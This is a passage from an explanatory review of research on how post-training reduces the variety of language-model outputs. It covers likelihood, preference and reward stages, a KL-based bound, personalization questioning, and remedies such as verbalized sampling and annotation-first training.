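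In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested three versions of the newer Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, sampling 16 outputs per prompt. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between outputs changed, as a percentage of the text-prediction model's average. The preference stage fits the model directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model, but has the same penalised optimum. The reward stage rewards correct answers and has no penalty.

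| Version | Likelihood training on examples | Preference training | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Likelihood training caused most of the loss of variety in both full pipelines. The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, and it lost the most variety. The Instruct version started from the Think version's first stage and was then trained on a broader mix of examples, which restored some of the lost variety. The RL-Zero result shows that training on rewards doesn't always destroy variety, although those rewards did not come from human preferences.

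Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The Think and Instruct versions' stories had become much more alike, but a judging model rated them above the text-prediction model's stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all their variety but were rated higher in only about half of these comparisons.

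The stories also show that counting different words can be misleading. The Think version's score on a corrected form of distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which looks like a large improvement, but the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### When likelihood training narrows replies and when it widens them

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training on example answers could cause collapse without any reward. The better a model fitted the examples, the less varied its stories became, and adding examples reduced variety further. Larger text-prediction models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among released assistants, the larger models wrote less varied stories. Springer and colleagues explain that the examples cover a narrower range of content than the original training text, and that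 larger models imitate this narrower range more closely.

Skobelev and colleagues obtained the opposite result by training on human answers. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. On survey questions, three of four small assistants started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models gave more varied answers than human programmers. Likelihood training on human data moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

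They also prove that this has to happen if training comes close enough to its target. If $C_{\text{human}}$ and $C_{\text{model}}$ are the probabilities that two answers coincide, then

$$|C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of the model from the human answers, the quantity that likelihood training lowers. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1.

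The two results are compatible. Likelihood training reproduces the variety of its examples, whether they come from a human population or from two other chatbots. The proof does not cover later training on a reward, because that training has a different target.

### Asking every user the same questions

Reward training can also bring back the older problem of different people getting the same response. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system that asks five questions about a user's preferences before a fixed model answers the user's request. As a baseline, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with policy gradient, using a judging model's score for how well the final answer suited a simulated user as the reward.

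On competition maths problems, the reward-trained model asked every user the same questions. On three other sets of problems, two users who answered a question differently got different next questions only 21% to 28% of the time. In one example, one user strongly wanted a conversational tone and another strongly rejected it. The model then asked both about academic citations, which neither cared about.

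Answers written for the average user, without asking any questions, suited users better than answers written after the questions on three of the four sets. Bose and colleagues' alternative first learned which preferences tend to occur together, then chose each question based on the user's previous answers. It changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time and suited users better on all four sets.

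Bose and colleagues blame this failure on the single reward at the end, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. A fixed list of questions that works tolerably for most people is then easier to learn than one that responds to each user. Human raters' preference for familiar text cannot explain the failure, because the reward came from a judging model with access to each simulated user's preferences. Li and colleagues had faced the same problem with a single reward in 2016, when they used one total to adjust every line of a dialogue.

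### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes and their probabilities. The most probable answer to this request contains five different jokes, even though the most probable answer to a request for one may always be the same joke. The scores in the table are averages over several models, and a score of 100 would mean that the outputs had nothing in common.

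| Task | One reply per request | List of replies | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced much of the gain, especially for jokes. People who rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4 gave 1.83 to single requests, 2.93 to lists and 3.01 to lists with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking a model to list all its answers.

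The prompt helps, which suggests that the alternatives survive training. Jang and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, whose error averaged 0.52 when it made one random choice at a time but 0.03 when it described the probabilities in a single reply. Some losses are harder to reverse. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements and found that the models also became worse at arguing the other side on request. In Springer and colleagues' tests, asking for several stories made assistants' stories more varied, but still less varied than those of text-prediction models.

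Banning a model's most common outputs still makes it favour others, as in 2017, when deleting one stock phrase from the training data made another the favourite. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied nearly 45,000 stories by 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Banning a list of names made the models settle on new favourites, many of them invented. A better method had the model propose several sets of names with probabilities, then favoured sets whose names had seldom appeared in earlier stories. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

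### Changing the training target

Other remedies change the training objective. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs among the current samples, so that training no longer reinforces a common outcome more in total than an equally good rare one. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary reward training settled on one, while the corrected version found all four. The correction resembles the mutual information score, but it divides by how often a reply follows the given message instead of how often the reply occurs overall. For open-ended replies, a program would first have to group differently worded replies that count as the same outcome.

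GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the best model spreads its probability over several good outputs. A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), describes methods that keep rare but high-quality replies in the preference data, or that reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Springer and colleagues have the model write a short description of a text's topic and content before the text itself. Later training changes how the model writes from a given description but not which descriptions it produces. This method reduced the loss of variety by up to a factor of six. It is similar to the latent-variable networks of 2016, which also determined the content of a reply before its wording.

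Dierking and colleagues' method lets developers specify how often each perspective should appear, then raises the reward while keeping the model close to those shares. Within each perspective, the best model is still the penalised optimum. In their experiments, the method improved the reward on one question of values while moving the model's stated views on another closer to the chosen distribution. Someone has to choose the shares, whereas in ordinary preference training they depend on the raters' majority and the size of $\beta$.
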